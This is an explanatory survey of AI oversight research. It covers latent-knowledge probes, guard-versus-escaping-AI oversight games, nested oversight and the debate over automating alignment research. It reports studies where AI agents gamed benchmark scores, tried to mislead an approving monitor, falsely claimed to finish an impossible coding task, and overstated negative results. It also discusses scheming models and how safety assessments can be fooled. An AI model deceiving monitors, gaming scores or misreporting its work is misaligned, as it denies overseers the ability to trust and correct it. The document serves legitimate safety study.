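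*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023) describes a way to train a probe without labels. It turns each question into a pair of contradictory statements, one answering yes and the other no, and looks for a signal in the model's activity that treats the pair consistently. The probe minimises:

$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

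Each p is the probability that the probe assigns to one of the statements. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Many things besides truth have this consistency. If a person believes a statement, they usually disbelieve its opposite, so a prediction of that person's beliefs passes the same test. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a fictional character's opinion to the text and showed that the probe could learn to detect that opinion instead of the right answer.

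The most direct way to tell the two strategies apart is to test a model on questions that its labellers predictably get wrong but someone else can answer correctly. A model that follows the outdated guideline on the 50 statements has learned to predict the physicians. Developers could also change what the labeller can see without changing the facts, for example by adding a second camera to the vault. A truthful model's answer should stay the same. These tests can detect a model that predicts a particular group of labellers, but a model that predicts the best-informed expert would pass them all. Its answers would differ from a truthful model's only on questions that no expert can answer, and nobody could mark those answers.

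### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini, named after the escape artist. For general ability, they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. They also gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game, based on its results:

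$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

E_H and E_G are the two players' ratings in that game. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and then level off. The slope of that line shows how much a Guard or a Houdini gains from being more capable. The last column of the table gives the estimated success of oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's, a gap at which Arena users would prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time.

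| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | Guard; debaters hardly gain | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep a fictional AI from escaping | Guard; the fictional AI hardly gains | 9.4% |

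The percentages depend heavily on the rules of each game, so the slopes are easier to compare. A judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time in debate, while a random player would almost never win the other games, which helps explain why the result for debate looks much better.

These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Each step is easier than one large jump, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, both gain equally from general ability, and the total gap is 500 points. With one step, the Houdini is 300 points ahead and the Guard wins 15% of the time. With two steps, the Guard has a 43% chance at each, or 18% overall. With three, it has a 55% chance at each, but the overall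 chance falls to 16%.

The figures for a gap of 400 are extrapolations, since the 14 models' Arena ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. These ratings also measure which answers people prefer, which is not quite the same as ability. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to deceive but did not train them to, and a system trained against a particular Guard could be much harder to catch. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid the faults better.

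Wargames is furthest from real supervision. The players only described their plans, and a third language model decided what happened and whether the AI had escaped. This third model often reused the same ideas. For example, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the games. Backdoor Code is closer to a task that reviewers do, but its faults only had to get past automated tests and an AI auditor, and were often obvious to people.

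All the Guards were AI models, which developers can replace with more capable ones. A human supervisor doesn't improve with each new generation of models, so her chances depend on how much more capable the Houdini becomes. Better Guards help her only if she can trust them, and nested oversight assumes that a model is trustworthy once it has passed the previous step. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results. But if one Guard misses a deception, the deceptive model becomes the next Guard, and the chances of success at later steps no longer apply.

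## Human judgement in automated alignment research

In nested oversight, a trusted model only has to check its successor. Many researchers also want AI systems to do the research that would make the successor safe. People would then have to judge studies, and eventually whole bodies of research, produced by systems that may know more than they do.

### The case for handing over the work

In 2022 Jan Leike proposed first building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a system just good enough to help solve the rest of the problem. A year later he and Ilya Sutskever led a new OpenAI team that gave itself four years to align superintelligent AI, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Following the same approach, the team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and have it do the remaining work.

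Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives a detailed defence of automating alignment research. His target is a system that safely does every intellectual task in the field at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who could build a safe superintelligence unaided could also build this system. Automation might even work where people alone would fail.

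The other argument is about speed. If AI takes over the research that makes systems more capable while safety research still depends on human researchers, those researchers will probably run out of time. A thousand copies of a system working day and night at ten times human speed would do as much work each week as 42,000 people with 40-hour jobs.

Bowkis and colleagues, who criticise the plan, describe how it would work. Developers start with a model that they have good reason to trust. That model and human researchers study how to align a slightly more capable one, then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, the new model joins the workforce that assesses the next one. Keeping each increase in capability small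 is meant to ensure that each model can do the research required of it.

Carlsmith expects some kinds of research to be easier to hand over to AI than others. He is optimistic about work that aims to improve a measurable score, and fairly optimistic about experimental work, because researchers can use the results to correct their mistakes. He worries most about conceptual research, such as judging a safety argument that nobody can yet test, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement. He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve how conceptual research is evaluated. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

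### Ten failures with measurable success

In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated alignment research on problems where progress can be measured numerically. They gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including sycophancy, deception and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

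For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed, similar to the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

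The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in longer conversations.

The comparison with people needs more caution. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to write down an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the people never saw a result or had a chance to revise, whereas the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 8 points too high.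 Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They found separately that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which is better evidence on whether the agents need guidance on problems of this kind.

The agents needed people to decide what to measure. When they optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases they tried to mislead the AI monitor that approved their code. None of the reported methods came from cheating. However, the monitor and the final reviewer of suspected cheating were both Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model recognised in its own work.

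In a further test, which is close to what the plan requires, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Like the main experiment, the test does not show what the agents would do about a failure that nobody has written a benchmark for.

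### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no numerical score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, and some of each paper's authors reviewed the AI's attempt. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in data that make a model unreliable. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for its own reasoning, and separate credit for experiments.

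The authors rejected both AI papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical faults themselves. Their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then wrote up the negative results as if they were findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

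AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing model never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The reviews are therefore weak evidence that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it.

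Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and were co-authors of the evaluation. The team discloses that some members were publicly sceptical of imminent runaway AI progress. Still, the papers' faults were plain enough that reviewer bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but the team had not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5.

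Reviewers would find less obvious faults harder to catch. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

### A misleading assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could end in disaster even if no model is scheming against its developers at the start. Their argument begins with the safety assessment. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or signals from its internal activity. Somebody then has to take on two fuzzy tasks, judging how much can be inferred about the model in use from a good result on one substitute, and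 how much from all the results together.

People get such judgements systematically wrong. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and it took experiments and a new theory to change their minds. AI systems trained on such judgements to do research will learn the mistakes too, as models do in RLHF, and human review will remove only the errors that people notice. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* had raised the same objection to Leike's proposal, arguing that a search for research that looks promising to reviewers also finds research that fools them.

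Science usually recovers from shared mistakes because later results expose them, but a mistake in a safety assessment may be exposed only after a dangerous system has been released. A confident but wrong assessment is therefore much worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have no solution can still withhold the model.

Human research contains undetected errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI research will be harder to spot:

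- Developers train AI systems to win approval more directly than anyone trains a scientist, which pushes the remaining errors towards reviewers' blind spots.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test.
- Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so their studies are more likely to be wrong in the same way.
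- AI can produce so many studies that nobody can keep track of how they depend on one another.
- Aligning a superintelligent system may take arguments that no person can follow.

These reasons don't all have equal support. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which training made faulty code harder to catch, supports the point about approval, and Goel and colleagues' work on shared mistakes supports the point about correlation. The point about arguments beyond human understanding is a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues accept that today's errors are often easy to see. They cite a company test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Kirgis and colleagues' agents reported their negative results honestly but failed through poor judgement, which experts noticed at once.

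### Ten studies that share a flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when each study in it is individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming and all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the new model is scheming, and each study has a probability q of missing it. Suppose there is also a probability s of a shared flaw that makes every study miss it. For n studies:

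$$P(\text{all mislead}) = s + (1-s)\,q^{\,n}$$

| Evidence, with q = 20% | Chance that every study misleads |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | About 1 in 10 million |
| Ten studies with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | About 1 in 20 |
| A hundred studies with the same 5% chance | About 1 in 20 |
| Two groups of five, each with its own separate 5% chance | About 1 in 400 |

Adding ninety studies that use the same method as the original ten strengthens the evidence very little, while splitting the original ten between two unrelated methods makes it about twenty times as strong. AI makes additional studies easy to run, but copies of one model may not supply methods that fail independently.

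Suppose the assessors start by giving the model an even chance of scheming, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. If they treated the studies as independent, then after ten passes they would put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 10 million. The right answer is about 1 in 21. To reach it, they would need to estimate the chance of a flaw that nobody has found, which is again a fuzzy judgement.

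Checking studies in pairs won't always reveal that their results depend on one another. If two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research results can depend on one another in groups like this, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly as models gain new abilities.

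Much alignment research assumes that models reason in text that people can read. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute and concluded that current oversight depends on properties such as readable reasoning, many of which are likely to erode. Methods that could replace them are not yet mature. If readable reasoning disappeared, or stopped reflecting what a model was doing, every study that relied on it would weaken at the same time.

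### Easier tasks, better protocols and audits of understanding

Since approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, developers could train AI researchers on ones that are easier to grade and hope the skill carries over. For instance, a model that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might then be able to design a better one. Bowkis and colleagues object that such a model learns only what the existing tests measure. In weak-to-strong experiments, student models have outperformed their supervisors, but researchers could measure this because they had the right answers.

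Carlsmith would estimate step by step how well training on problems people can grade carries over to problems they can't. If people can grade problems at two levels of difficulty, they can train a model on the easier level, test it on the harder one, and use the result to predict its performance at a third level that they can't grade. This is reasonable evidence if difficulty increases smoothly, but weak evidence if the third level needs a different kind of judgement. A scheming model could also behave well at the first two levels on purpose.

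Scalable oversight might improve the training signal directly. Breaking a safety assessment into parts can help if people judge the parts better than the whole, although it still leaves fuzzy questions, such as how relevant one experiment is to the new model. Combining the answers is harder, because each is a probability and they depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine such answers.

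One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to score these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read and fewer connections to work out. However, if the original conclusions share a flaw, a good condensed version will reproduce it. The method would help catch such a flaw only if people could spot it more easily in five studies than in five hundred.

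Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether staff understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the staff, who would have to explain the design, code and results without help from AI. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work until the staff can show that they understand it, and repeated failures would bring wider restrictions.

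The audits are samples, so how many a company needs depends on how common the problem is. If a fraction f of projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one is:

$$P(\text{at least one fail}) = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of projects are below standard, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in twenty is below standard, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing projects that show signs of hasty review.

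Understanding may be worth measuring separately from approval. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Under the definition of "leads", a person supervises and approves the output, but Bodkin and colleagues note that this does not require the person to understand it. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well.

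Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and passing one would not make a study correct, since staff could explain ten papers perfectly while believing the false theory behind all ten. Staff would also not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry understands these well. But audits could reveal that nobody is exercising the judgement on which the safety assessment depends. They would also sacrifice some of the speed that made automation attractive, because research could go no faster than somebody could learn it.

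### Premises that defenders could reject

Defenders can reply that people judge research well enough for the plan to work. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, claims that evaluating academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. Carlsmith adds that the first automated researchers only need to match the best human ones, and that anyone who expects people to solve alignment unaided already assumes they would recognise a solution. A participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* similarly argues that if proposals are no easier to evaluate than to produce, good human proposals will also struggle to convince anybody. This reply is strong against the claim that human review is worthless, but weaker against the claim that AI research is harder to review than human research, because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, colleagues often have good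 evidence that a human researcher is honestly trying to get the answer right.

The premise that the work contains many fuzzy judgements can also be challenged. Carlsmith thinks building the first trustworthy AI researcher may mostly take the kinds of experiments people already do, with no major conceptual advance. Chen and colleagues' results fit this view, but Kirgis and colleagues' do not, because their agents failed at experimental research. Carlsmith also grants that someone must combine the experiments into a risk assessment, the step where Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors.

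Defenders can also dispute that there will be only one chance. Companies release models in modest steps, and Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Small steps help if misalignment becomes visible while a model is still too weak to do lasting damage, but not if it stays hidden until a model is capable enough for it to matter.

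One can also accept most of the criticism and still support the plan. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than safety research, because developers can judge it by measures such as revenue and can repeat a failed attempt. If so, declining to automate safety research would leave it further behind. This assumes that capabilities research will not be paused. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long pause, but he considers restraint extremely important because even a trustworthy AI researcher needs time to do the work.
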